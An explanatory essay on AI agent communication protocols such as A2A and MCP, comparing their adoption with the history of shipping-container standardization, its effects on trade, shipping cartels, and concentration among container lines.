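# What Communication Standards for AI Agents Can Learn from Containerization and the Internet

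## What are AI agent communication standards, and why compare them with shipping containers?

AI agent communication standards are published rules that let AI agents from different companies find one another, exchange messages and hand over work. An AI agent is a program that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling other software or messaging another agent. For example, a program that compares train timetables, picks a train and buys the ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is not. Two standards matter most at present. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data.

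British regulators describe agents in similar terms in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which several of them coordinate. According to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*, the paper lists three core capabilities of an agent: reasoning and planning, which turn a request into a sequence of steps; the use of outside tools; and memory.

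A protocol is an agreed set of rules for the form, order and meaning of messages between systems. For example, web browsers use HTTP to request pages in a form that every web server recognizes. A standard is a published specification that many independent parties follow so that their products work together without custom connections, an ability called interoperability. Most agent protocols have too few followers to count as standards. IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* lists seven and warns that many are at an early stage and not widely used. One of the seven, IBM's own Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in August 2025.

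### The work that a shared protocol saves

Suppose 20 companies each run a platform for AI agents, and agents on every platform need to reach agents on every other. Without a shared protocol, engineers must build a connection for each pair of platforms. For n platforms, that is n(n − 1)/2 connections, so 20 platforms need 190. With a shared protocol, each company writes one adapter, a piece of software that translates between its own platform and the protocol, so 20 adapters are enough. The difference grows with the number of platforms, and 100 platforms would need 4,950 connections or 100 adapters. Adding a 21st platform to the original 20 takes 20 new connections without the protocol and one adapter with it.

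The formula gives an upper bound on the saving because few companies need to connect to all the others. A connection built for one pair can also be simpler than an adapter for a general protocol, which has to handle cases the pair would never meet.

Still, the problem is real. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own announcement, every new pairing of agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) required custom code before A2A. The project has an interest in that account, but Dougherty, an independent developer, describes much the same problem in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (2026). Every framework Dougherty tried came with its own custom interface.

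Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising technology company Adform, estimates that custom integrations with the platforms through which publishers sell advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work, five to seven times the 50 days needed with a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). This is one executive's estimate. Schlosser also says that neither of the industry's two rival agent protocols, AAMP and AdCP, runs at scale. Having two protocols adds work, because a company that wants to reach partners on both must write two adapters.

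The same arithmetic creates a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The first company to adopt a protocol gains nothing, because it has no one to communicate with. The twentieth gains 19 partners with one adapter, and each of those 19 gains a partner. Newcomers therefore have reason to choose a protocol that is well ahead, even if a rival is better designed.

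### One exchange over A2A, from start to finish

In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) describes a planner agent that delegates a task to a vendor's agent it has never interacted with. The task is to find a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport. A2A calls the planner the client and the vendor's agent the remote agent.

The client first fetches the vendor's Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a fixed path on the vendor's web domain. The card lists the agent's name and provider, its skills with example requests, the addresses where it accepts messages, and how clients can log in. The card is public, and Ghumare warns developers against putting it behind a login, because new clients could then never discover the agent. A client can also get a card from a registry, a directory of agents, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that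 the specification defines no standard interface for registries.

Next the client goes through the vendor's addresses, which are listed in order of preference, and picks the first one it supports. Each address comes with a protocol version and one of three technical ways to carry messages. The client then authenticates with a method that the card allows. This can be an API key, which is a secret string that the vendor issues; a common web login system (HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0 or OpenID Connect); or mutual TLS, in which each side presents a digital certificate to the other.

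The client can now send its message, which has a role (user or agent) and one or more parts, each containing text, a file or structured data. For the route, one line of text is enough. The remote agent may reply immediately with a message, which ends the exchange. For longer work, it opens a task with its own identifier, and the client follows that task.

A task is always in one of eight states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines them along these lines:

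| State | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | Active | The remote agent has acknowledged the task. |
| WORKING | Active | The remote agent is processing the task. |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | Interrupted | The remote agent needs more information to go on. |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | Interrupted | The remote agent needs further credentials to go on. |
| COMPLETED | Terminal | The task finished successfully. |
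| FAILED | Terminal | The task ended with an error. |
| CANCELED | Terminal | The task stopped before completion because of a cancellation. |
| REJECTED | Terminal | The remote agent will not perform the task, either from the outset or after a closer look. |

The specification has a ninth value, UNSPECIFIED, which is a programming placeholder. If the routing agent needs a departure time, it moves the task to INPUT_REQUIRED, and the client replies with another message under the same task identifier. Sending a message to a task in a terminal state produces an error, so any further request needs a new task.

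By default, the client's call stays open until the task finishes or stops for input. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job. For long jobs, the client can ask for an immediate return and then poll for updates at intervals, receive them as they happen over an open connection, or register a web address where the remote agent posts them.

When the route is ready, the remote agent sends it as an artifact (A2A's term for a task's output, such as a document, an image or a block of data) and marks the task COMPLETED. Because the remote agent sets the task's state itself, the client has to check the route to find out whether it really avoids tolls.

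The client never sees how the remote agent works. It has a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but the agent's reasoning, memory, tools and choice of AI model stay hidden. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this as a principle, "Opaque Execution", under which agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations." A vendor can therefore offer an agent without exposing its methods, and can replace the model behind it without the client needing to change anything or knowing about it.

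### How MCP differs

MCP governs the connection between an agent and the things it uses. Google's *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* gives the example of an agent that manages a restaurant kitchen and has to check inventory and email suppliers. Without a standard, a developer writes custom code for each service, and a service with a dozen functions can require a dozen custom tools. With MCP, the team that runs the service maintains an MCP server that lists its tools in a common format, and the agent discovers them automatically. In an MCP call, the agent names a tool, supplies the inputs, gets back a result and decides what to do next. Over A2A, the agent describes a job and the remote agent works out the steps. A2A Protocol calls MCP the vertical layer and A2A the horizontal one.

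Developers often use both, and Ghumare expects an A2A agent to call MCP servers to do its work. The vendor's routing agent might reach a map database that way, without the client seeing it. The boundary between the two protocols is not always clear. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, has published reference agents that buy and sell advertising space. Rijo reports that they communicate mainly over MCP and use A2A only for conversational queries, even though both sides are agents.

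### Current versions and actual use

A2A's specification reached version 1.0 on March 12, 2026. By November 2026 the project had followed it with a small update, 1.0.1, and had put out a release candidate for 1.1. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, has housed A2A since June 2025. In August 2026 it moved A2A into its Agentic AI Foundation, which already housed the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP names its versions by date. Its fifth specification, 2026-07-28, has a stateless core, which means a server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones.

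Both protocols are young enough that a new version can break working software. Ghumare, who wrote about A2A in 2025, now considers almost everything in that year's guides, including Ghumare's own, wrong in the details. Adapters also take time to catch up. A2A's official JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did, according to the second part of the same guide, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*.

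It is harder to establish how many companies use A2A. The project says more than 150 organizations support the protocol, up from the 50 or so partners Google named at its launch. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud platforms, and the business software companies Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Atlassian have adopted it. The project also reports live use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reported more than 22,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on GitHub, the site where developers share code. By August 2026 there were roughly 25,000. But stars measure interest, not use, and a product that supports A2A may never send a task to another company's agent.

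There is much less evidence of traffic. Dougherty, who thinks A2A is the right tool for the job, wrote in September 2026 that its usage remained low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still took place on a single machine. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page of the software directory APIs.io, counts 421 providers in its network that publish an Agent Card, of which 258 (61%) conform to version 1.0.0 of the specification. That count can understate use, because a company that uses A2A among its own agents doesn't need to publish a card, or overstate it, because a published card may never have attracted a client.

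The cloud data company Eon uses A2A in-house. When three specialist agents within its assistant had to move into separate programs, its engineers chose A2A over writing a separate interface contract for each, and they would make the same choice again, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. But Eon built both ends of those connections, so its experience is weak evidence of how well A2A works between agents from companies with no existing relationship.

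Another figure in circulation is that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. It can be traced no further than the caption to the opening picture of Rijo's November 2026 explainer, which doesn't identify the firms, who counted them, or what counted as use. The figure agrees with Dougherty's impression but, without those details, doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

MCP adoption is further along than A2A's. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the toolkits developers use to build on MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of people involved, because automated systems fetch the same toolkits repeatedly, but the growth is hard to explain without heavy use. The evidence for A2A suggests wide support but, so far, little proven traffic between companies.

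### The comparison with containers

A shipping container is a steel box built to a standard that specifies its dimensions, its strength and the corner fittings that a crane grips, but not its contents. The same crane can therefore lift shoes or machine parts onto the same ship. An agent protocol does something similar for messages. A2A specifies how to address a message, label its parts and name the state of a task, but not how the sender reasons its way to the message. Agents can therefore handle messages from strangers without knowing how those messages were produced.

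The internet is a second precedent, and in some respects a closer one, because agent protocols run on top of it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compares agent protocols to HTTP and to TLS, which encrypts web traffic. It also compares the way agents connect over MCP and A2A to a USB-C plug.

Containers and internet protocols made it cheaper to move goods and data. They also affected things their specifications did not mention, three of which are relevant to agents. The first is market concentration, or how much of an industry ends up with a few companies. The second is security, because a box or message that passes through many hands unopened can carry something harmful. The third is labor, because a standard that removes handling also removes the jobs of the people who did it.

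That history may bear on four design questions that people who write agent protocols now face. The first is which harms a communication standard can reduce and which it cannot (safety). The second is how an agent can prove who it is and on whose authority it acts (identity). The third is how an outsider can later reconstruct who did what, when and with whose permission (auditability). The fourth is how to prevent a few parties from gaining control of a standard, or of a service that everyone needs in order to use it, and turning it to their own advantage (capture).

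## How did the shipping container become a world standard?

Before containers, dockworkers loaded most manufactured goods onto ships by hand, a method called break-bulk. A typical ocean ship of the 1950s carried around 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales, according to Marc Levinson's *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (2017). Workers unloaded each item from a truck or rail car into a warehouse. When the ship was ready, they carried the item to the dock and stacked it on a pallet. A winch lifted the pallet into the hold, where other workers unloaded it and stowed each item. At the end of the voyage, the process ran in reverse. Moving goods across an ocean often cost 15 or even 20% of their value, so many goods were not worth exporting.

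Before containers, handling cargo in port could cost more than the sea voyage. In 1954 researchers under the National Academy of Sciences calculated that moving the cargo of one ship, the S.S. Warrior, from American shippers to their customers in Germany cost $237,577. Cargo handling at the two ends made up 36.8% of the total and the sea voyage 11.5%, according to Levinson's history of the container, *The Box* (2006). German dockworkers earned less than a fifth of American wages, which kept the handling cost down. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) reports another estimate, for a truckload of medicine going from Chicago to Nancy in France, in which port costs were 48.7% of the total and ocean shipping 24.4%.

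The Warrior study suggested packing cargo in a way that avoided break-bulk. A sequel, the National Research Council's *Cargo Ship Loading*, examined loading in several American ports and found that even the existing method was performing below its capability.

### What the famous loading figure measures

The most often quoted figure about containers is a 97% fall in loading cost, from $5.83 a ton to 15.8 cents. The higher cost is for loading a break-bulk freighter in 1956, and the lower is for the first container ship of Malcom McLean, the American trucking entrepreneur who started the modern container business. Hicks's *Innovations in transportation* reproduces a passage that traces both costs to *The Box*.

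Both figures cover only loading cargo onto the ship. They leave out packing the box, buying boxes and cranes, the voyage and the journey inland, and they don't show what the customer paid. Writers often treat them as covering more. Fawcett, a retired maritime specialist at the University of Southern California, writes in an article also called *The Box* that ocean cargo "traveled" at more than $5 a ton in 1956 and at less than 20 cents once it went by container, as if the figures were the price of crossing an ocean.

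Containers also saved labor at the dock. *Evolution of a Box*, in Invention & Technology, recounts a 1958 New York Times comparison of McLean's ship Gateway City with a conventional ship on the same route. At Houston, 42 dockworkers unloaded and reloaded Gateway City's 226 containers in 14 hours, while the conventional ship needed 126 workers for 84 hours. The conventional ship therefore took 10,584 hours of labor, 18 times the 588 hours for Gateway City.

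The savings are smaller when more of the journey is counted. In 1966, when container services began crossing the Atlantic, the shipping line Moore-McCormack put the cost of loading at $2.00 to $2.50 a ton, 84 to 88% less than the $16.00 for conventional freight. A consultant estimated that three medium-size container ships could replace six break-bulk ships at half the capital cost and two-thirds of the operating cost. McLean estimated in 1967 that loading a container ship, sailing it to Vietnam and unloading it cost about half as much per ton as using a Navy-owned ship. He was selling that service, so the estimate may be generous, but even that saving is far below 97%.

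### Every company its own box

On April 26, 1956, a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminum truck bodies onto the deck of the Ideal-X, a converted tanker, which carried them to Houston. Malcom McLean had wanted to keep trucks out of traffic jams on the coastal highways. Federal rules barred trucking companies from owning ships, so he sold his profitable truck line and bought a shipping line, Pan-Atlantic, which he later renamed Sea-Land.

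The cargo box existed before McLean. Seatrain Lines had carried railway boxcars on ships since 1929, and the US military had a large stock of steel boxes called Conex containers, about 100,000 by 1965 according to the National Research Council's *Case Studies in Maritime Innovation* (1978). Levinson argues that McLean's real contribution was seeing that the box would save little unless ports, ships, cranes, trucks and trains all changed to suit it.

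Competitors that followed Sea-Land each chose a container length to suit their own trade. Sea-Land's first containers were 33 feet long, and it then settled on 35 feet, the longest that trucks could carry on the highways leading to its New Jersey base. Matson sailed between California and Hawaii, and its biggest cargo was canned pineapple. A 35-foot container full of cans would have been too heavy for a crane, and Matson's studies pointed to 24 feet. Grace Line chose 17 feet to suit Venezuela's mountain roads.

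Containers differed in strength as well as length. Some could carry the weight of a stack, while others would collapse at the bottom of one, as Levinson explains in an article for the Australian National Maritime Museum. Sea-Land put cranes on its ships, while Matson put them on the dock. Some companies saw an advantage in incompatibility. The New York Central Railroad used its own container design so that customers couldn't send freight by the rival Pennsylvania Railroad.

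A customer whose goods were in one shipping line's container might have to wait for space on that line's ships, and could send the goods only to ports that the line served.

### Agreeing on lengths

The push for a common size came from a customer, the US Navy, which feared that in a war it would have to supply troops with incompatible ships carrying incompatible boxes. At its urging, American transport companies began talks in 1958. Engineers from ship lines, railroads, trucking firms and container makers did most of the work, first in American committees and later in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to ISO's *Friendship Among Equals* (1997), delegates from 25 countries had agreed in London in 1946 to found ISO, with countries that measured in inches on one side and metric countries on the other.

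Herbert Hall, a retired engineer from the aluminum company Alcoa, which made sheet metal for containers, chaired the main American committee. Its subcommittee had endorsed lengths close to those already in use: 12, 17, 24 and 35 feet. Hall wanted 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet because those sizes could be combined. A truck that could take one 40-foot box could also take two 20-foot boxes, which are made an inch and a half short of 20 feet so that a pair fits. Railroads and ship lines objected that loading four 10-foot boxes cost four times as much as loading one 40-foot box. Hall warned that a higher board would reject the subcommittee's list. The task force promptly approved 10, 20 and 40 feet and dropped the rest.

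So the lengths came from an appealing ratio and a chair who, in Levinson's words, "knew little about the economics of using containers." Sources give different years for the moment when the container became standard, largely because they refer to different decisions:

| Year | Who decided | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | American standards committee | Sent its recommended lengths, including 10, 20 and 40 feet, to members for a vote |
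| 1961 | US Federal Maritime Board | Set boxes at 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and limited construction subsidies to container ships designed for those sizes |
| 1964 | ISO | Adopted the four American lengths, plus a few smaller sizes that Europeans favored |
| 1965 | ISO | Set requirements for strength and lifting |
| By 1966 | ISO | Agreed that boxes moving internationally should be 20 or 40 feet long |

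Bernhofen and colleagues supply the dates from 1961 to 1965, and Levinson's museum article the last one.

### The corner fittings and the patents

Besides a standard length, containers needed a standard way for cranes to grip them. Keith Tantlinger, an engineer McLean hired in 1955, had designed corner posts with sockets at each end. A frame hanging from the crane lowered a cone-shaped lock into each top socket and turned it to secure the box. Sea-Land applied for a patent on the system and threatened to sue anyone who copied it.

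Other companies therefore designed their own fittings, and a Sea-Land crane couldn't lift a Grace Line box. Adopting a rival's design would have meant replacing the fittings on every container, buying new lifting gear and paying the rival a license fee.

The industry's leaders regarded McLean as an outsider and had left him out of the talks. When they could not agree, they turned to him, and he let everyone use Sea-Land's patents royalty-free. Levinson writes that this came after "a decade of fruitless bargaining," but the talks began only in 1958, so a full decade would put the release in about 1968. According to the museum article, the patents had been released and the bargaining was over by 1966. The 1968 date can't be right if ISO settled how containers would be lifted in 1965 on the basis of those patents.

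We can only infer why McLean released the patent. Making it free increased the chance that cranes everywhere would fit Sea-Land's boxes, which may have been worth more to the company than the fees. Rival companies no longer had to pay those fees to switch, but they still had to replace their fittings and lifting gear.

ISO's standard left out Sea-Land's 35-foot length and Matson's 24-foot length. Invention & Technology reports that Sea-Land had to pay to convert a number of its ships, whose steel racks held 35-foot boxes. Yet in 1965 the two companies' boxes made up two-thirds of all containers that US ship lines owned, and only 16% of the containers in service had a standard length. Matson's executive vice president, Norman Scott, complained that "there is no magic in mathematical symmetry." ISO had published a specification that few followed, and most agent protocols are in roughly the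 same position today.

### How the standard won

Government money helped change that. The 1961 subsidy rule gave shipbuilders a reason to use the official sizes before customers wanted them. Military freight then filled the early ships. According to industry rumor, more than 90% of the cargo on Sea-Land's first transatlantic voyage in 1966 was military. In 1967 the company won a contract to supply American troops in Vietnam that paid for the round trip, so the ships came back empty at no cost to Sea-Land. From 1968 the ships stopped in Japan on the way home and filled with televisions and stereos. Much of this early cargo moved in Sea-Land's own 35-foot boxes, so this traffic is better evidence for how containers spread than for the merits of ISO's lengths.

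From 1966 to 1983, 122 of the 157 countries that Bernhofen and colleagues studied began handling containers at a port or rail terminal. In Britain, the share of trade suitable for containers that was actually shipped in them rose from about 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. Ports had to rebuild to handle containers. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) used the arrival of containers to study how port development affects cities, and found that it increases a city's population but also brings local costs.

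The ISO specification behind this growth covered only the box's outer size, strength and lifting fittings. It did not cover how anyone but the shipper would know what was inside, or require ship lines to own their boxes. Once any carrier could handle any box, leasing companies expanded their fleets, and shippers could use containers without buying them.

The specification also left out prices, which could determine whether containers were worth using. American railroads had tried containers long before McLean, charging by weight regardless of contents. In 1931 the federal regulator ruled that they could not charge less for a container than for the same weight of the most expensive item in it, which made containers uneconomical on the railroads. On international sea routes, cartels of shipping lines known as conferences set the rates.

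### Did containers increase trade?

World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990, but tariffs fell over the same period, so the growth alone doesn't show what containers did. Bernhofen and colleagues tried to separate the two. They found the year in which each country first handled containers, and counted a pair of countries as containerized once both had done so. They then followed trade between pairs from 1962 to 1990, product group by product group, in steps of about five years. In simplified form, they estimated:

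change in log trade = β₁ × (pair becomes containerized) + β₂ × (pair becomes containerized × product fits in a container) + controls

The controls remove the effects of anything that changed a country's total trade, or a product's worldwide trade, in a given period. They also include free trade agreements and membership of GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

Among 22 industrialized countries, the estimated effect of containerization on the logarithm of trade (β₁) was 0.987 for the first five years, 0.842 for the next five and 0.766 for the five after that. These add up to 2.595, which means that trade was about 13.4 times (e^2.595) as large after 15 years, a rise of 1,240%. By the same method, a free trade agreement raised trade by about 68% and GATT membership by 194%.

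The 1,240% estimate is probably too high, because countries whose trade was already booming had more reason to build container ports. Bernhofen and colleagues checked whether trade between future adopters was growing faster before containers arrived. Among industrialized countries, they found no faster growth in their main specification but did find it in some variations. Among all 157 countries, they found it consistently. They advise caution in crediting the extra trade to containers.

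Their second estimate, β₂, compares goods that were suitable for containers with goods that were not, as classified in a 1968 study by German engineers. Between industrialized countries that had both adopted containers, trade in suitable goods grew 17.4% more over five years than trade in unsuitable ones, with no significant difference in growth after that. Other explanations are harder to find for this result, because they would have to favor only the goods that fit in containers. The estimate may be too low, since rebuilt ports and railways could also have helped goods shipped outside containers.

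Tariff cuts could also explain some of the growth in trade. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, points out that the Kennedy Round, an international round of tariff cuts, concentrated its cuts on goods that fit in containers. The controls in the trade study account for cuts that were the same everywhere, but they can miss cuts that differed from country to country. Containers probably did increase trade, but 17.4% is a safer estimate of the effect than 1,240%, and even that may include some of the effect of tariffs.

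Shipping prices give much less support to the popular story. Hummels (2007) found in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* that ocean freight, as a share of the value of the goods, was not much lower than in the 1950s, because rising costs had largely canceled the gains from technology. Ocean rates rose between 1974 and 1984, after the oil price shocks. In a study of American imports cited by Bernhofen and colleagues, Blonigen and Wilson (2008) found that raising the containerized share of trade by 1% lowered shipping costs by only 0.05%.

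These findings are compatible with containers having increased trade. Hummels compares freight rates with those of earlier decades, while the trade study compares country pairs that used containers with pairs that did not in the same years. Higher fuel prices raised costs for both groups, so containers could have given the pairs that used them an advantage even while freight rates overall stayed flat.

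A freight rate also covers only part of what a shipper pays. Containers cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34, which lowered the cost of the capital tied up in the cargo from about £2 a ton to £1. Theft and damage fell, and insurance on that route dropped from 24 pence a ton to 4. But the average cargo was worth about £60 a ton, so the two savings together come to only 2% of its value. They could matter more for a product whose parts cross several borders during manufacture, because the saving recurs at each crossing. Even so, it is hard to explain a 13-fold rise in trade with savings this small, which is another reason to prefer the lower estimate.

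Lower costs for a port or ship line may not reach the customer. In Britain and Europe, the cargo a dockworker handled per hour rose from 1.7 tons in 1965 to 30 tons about five years later. Bridgman found that labor costs at major US ports fell little despite enormous gains in productivity, and that freight rates did not drop when containers arrived. He attributes this to the market power of the ports. Whether shippers got the savings depended on competition at the ports and among ship lines, which ISO's specification did not cover.

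## Did open standards keep shipping and internet services competitive?

Open standards only partly kept shipping and internet services competitive. They made it easier for new firms to enter both markets and for customers to change suppliers, but a few large firms dominate both today. Ten shipping lines operate about 86% of the world's container capacity. Anyone can run an email server, yet Google and Microsoft handle email for a large share of organizations.

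### A standard box made it easier to start a shipping line

A break-bulk line needed warehouses and skilled dock crews at every port. A container line needed much less of both, because customers packed the boxes themselves. Once boxes and cranes were compatible, a new line could also rent most of its equipment. It could charter ships from owners who ran no services of their own, lease boxes, and pay a port for each container the port's cranes lifted.

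Five of today's ten largest container lines were founded in the decade or so when the standard took hold. They are Evergreen (1968), MSC (1970), Yang Ming (1972), HMM (1976) and CMA (1978, now CMA CGM). MSC began with one second-hand cargo ship and is now the largest line in the world. The five operate about 46% of world capacity, according to Alphaliner data for July 2026 reproduced in Diario del Puerto's *Top Ten Shipping Companies 2026* (2026). Sea-Land, which started container shipping, sold its international services to Maersk in 1999.

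The timing alone doesn't show that the standard allowed these companies to enter the market, because Asian exports were also booming and Taiwan's government set up Yang Ming. But a line with one or two ships probably couldn't have grown so fast if each port had needed special cranes for that line's containers.

A shipping line can still operate mostly with rented ships. ZIM, the Israeli line ranked tenth, owned 15 of its 115 ships in July 2026.

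### Cartels set the price of moving the box

Lower barriers to entry did not bring competitive prices at first. Shipping lines formed cartels, called conferences, that set rates on international routes and divided the cargo among their members. Many countries exempted them from competition law. On routes between Asia and Europe, conferences screened applicants and limited how many voyages each member could make, and some members pooled their revenue, while on Pacific routes lines could join or leave freely and US law forbade pooling.

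*Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (Otani, 2023) estimates how much the conferences added to prices. It uses conference freight rates and cargo volumes for both directions of the three main trades (transpacific, transatlantic and Asia–Europe), along with data on each line's ships, in an economic model that separates the cartel's effect on price from changes in demand and cost. From 1973 to 1979, conferences raised the price of moving one TEU (twenty-foot equivalent unit, the space taken by one 20-foot container) by $1,807 above the cost of carrying it. From 1980 to 1983, when the conferences were weaker, they added $998. These markups were roughly 30 to 70% of the average freight rate, depending on the route and period.

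The estimate depends on the model because Otani dates the cartels' decline to the same years on every route, leaving no unaffected route for comparison. He also had no prices for lines outside the conferences. In *Unified Container Shipping Industry Data From 1966* (Matsuda and Otani, 2022), retired executives recalled that these outsiders charged 20 to 30% less on the same routes. These recollections fit the view that new lines undercut the cartel using containers that any port could handle.

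Two events broke the conferences. Sea-Land, their biggest member, withdrew from a transpacific conference in 1980 to set its own rates. Then the US Shipping Act of 1984 required conferences on American routes to let individual members set their own rates. Otani associates the two dates with a 49% fall in conference rates. Matsuda and Otani found a sharp break in prices on all six directional routes by 1980. The price of new ships held fairly steady through those years, so cheaper ships are unlikely to explain the fall. International standards for the box had existed since the 1960s, but the cartels still charged high margins for more than a decade, until a member left and the law changed.

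The high margins also attracted new lines and shipbuilding. When Otani removed the conferences from the model for 1973 to 1983, customers gained 2 to 4% and lines' profits fell by 17 to 27%, so the total of the two changed by less than 1%. The larger gain came from lower spending on ships and market entry. Net of those costs, the benefit to society rose by 2.7% on the transpacific route and 4.4% on the Asia–Europe route. It rose by 64.3% on the transatlantic route, but only because the starting figure was so low. The calculation stops in 1983, so it leaves out the later use of ships that cartel profits paid for.

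### Why large lines pulled ahead

A standard box fits on a ship of any size, and a bigger ship carries each box at lower cost because doubling its capacity doesn't require twice the crew or fuel. By the 1970s, regular services relied mainly on ships of about 2,000 TEU. In 1988, American President Lines introduced a 4,300-TEU ship that was too wide for the Panama Canal. The largest ships now carry about 24,000 TEU. MarineLink's *Container Fleet Capacity to Top 34 Million TEU* (2026) reports that ships above 12,000 TEU grew from 30% to 40% of world capacity in five and a half years.

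Customers also want regular departures, which multiplies the cost. If a round trip between Asia and Europe takes 12 weeks, a line needs 12 ships to offer a weekly departure. With 24,000-TEU ships, that is 288,000 TEU of capacity. In July 2026, only twelve lines had total fleets larger than that. A smaller line can use smaller ships and pay more per box, or stay on shorter routes, as many regional lines do.

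Renting ships has also become harder for newcomers. Shipping lines now control 65% of fleet capacity, up from 57% in early 2021, according to MarineLink. Because the fleet grew by 10 million TEU, the remaining 35% is still more capacity than the remaining 43% was in 2021. But Masters (2026) reports in *Apex capacity* that MSC and CMA CGM have bought so many smaller second-hand ships from independent owners that charter prices have risen. Masters also reports that an MSC subsidiary aims to become the world's largest port terminal operator. The container standard ensures that a terminal's cranes can lift a rival line's containers, but it doesn't guarantee the rival's ships a convenient berth.

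### Fewer lines, grouped into alliances

According to Sea-Intelligence's *MSC's gain, Maersk and COSCO's loss*, today's ten largest lines had 55% of world capacity in 2010 and 86% in 2025. The top ten still had 86% on the July 2026 fleet list, with 29.1 million of roughly 34 million TEU. The comparison with 2010 somewhat overstates the rise in concentration, because Sea-Intelligence followed the current top ten back in time. Several of the largest lines of 2010 have since disappeared in mergers or bankruptcy, so the ten largest at that time must have held more than 55%.

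Still, few mid-sized global carriers remain. PortEconomics' *Upscale or die* describes a 2010 market with three lines above 1 million TEU and about 17 global carriers between 200,000 and 650,000 TEU. A wave of mergers followed. In 2017 Maersk took over Hamburg Süd, and COSCO announced it would buy OOCL. In 2018 the three big Japanese lines combined their container businesses as ONE. By July 2026 eight lines were above 1 million TEU.

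Mergers don't explain all of the largest lines' growth. Sea-Intelligence found that MSC gained nearly 10 percentage points of market share between 2010 and 2025 without buying another line, while Maersk's share fell by 0.9 points even though buying Hamburg Süd had added about 3 points. MSC's share reached a record 21.6% in June 2026, above Maersk's previous high of 19.3% in 2018, according to PortNews' *MSC's fleet share hits record 21.6% in Alphaliner ranking* (2026). MSC also has 2.39 million TEU of ships on order, slightly more than the fleet of Hapag-Lloyd, the fifth-largest line.

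Most large lines also belong to an alliance, whose members share space on one another's ships and coordinate schedules. Three lines that each contribute four ships to the 12-week route above can all sell a weekly departure. Unlike a conference, an alliance doesn't set a common price. *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, describes how the alliances re-formed in early 2025. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd formed the Gemini Cooperation; ONE, HMM and Yang Ming formed the Premier Alliance; and the Ocean Alliance of CMA CGM, COSCO and Evergreen continued unchanged. MSC left its alliance with Maersk and now operates alone. According to Container News' *Shipping alliances carriers and MSC control almost 83% of market*, the three alliances and MSC together have 82.9% of world capacity.

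### How concentrated is container shipping?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with a 20% share adds 400 points, while ten firms with 2% each add a total of 40. The table below applies the formula to the July 2026 fleet list, assuming a world fleet of 34.0 million TEU.

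| Line | Capacity (million TEU) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSC | 7.34 | 21.6 | 466 |
| Maersk | 4.73 | 13.9 | 193 |
| CMA CGM | 4.38 | 12.9 | 166 |
| COSCO | 3.64 | 10.7 | 114 |
| Hapag-Lloyd | 2.39 | 7.0 | 49 |
| ONE | 2.16 | 6.3 | 40 |
| Evergreen | 2.01 | 5.9 | 35 |
| HMM | 1.03 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Yang Ming | 0.76 | 2.2 | 5 |
| ZIM | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4 |
| All others, squared one by one | 4.88 | 14.3 | 8 |
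| **Total** | **34.0** | **100** | **about 1,090** |

Counting each alliance as a single firm gives a much higher result:

| Group | Capacity (million TEU) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean Alliance | 10.02 | 29.5 | 869 |
| MSC | 7.34 | 21.6 | 466 |
| Gemini Cooperation | 7.11 | 20.9 | 438 |
| Premier Alliance | 3.95 | 11.6 | 135 |
| All others, squared one by one | 5.57 | 16.4 | 12 |
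| **Total** | **34.0** | **100** | **about 1,920** |

Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index in such a market by more than 100 points. Container shipping is well below the 1,800 threshold if each company counts separately, but above it if each alliance counts as one company. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500, which container shipping doesn't reach by either count.

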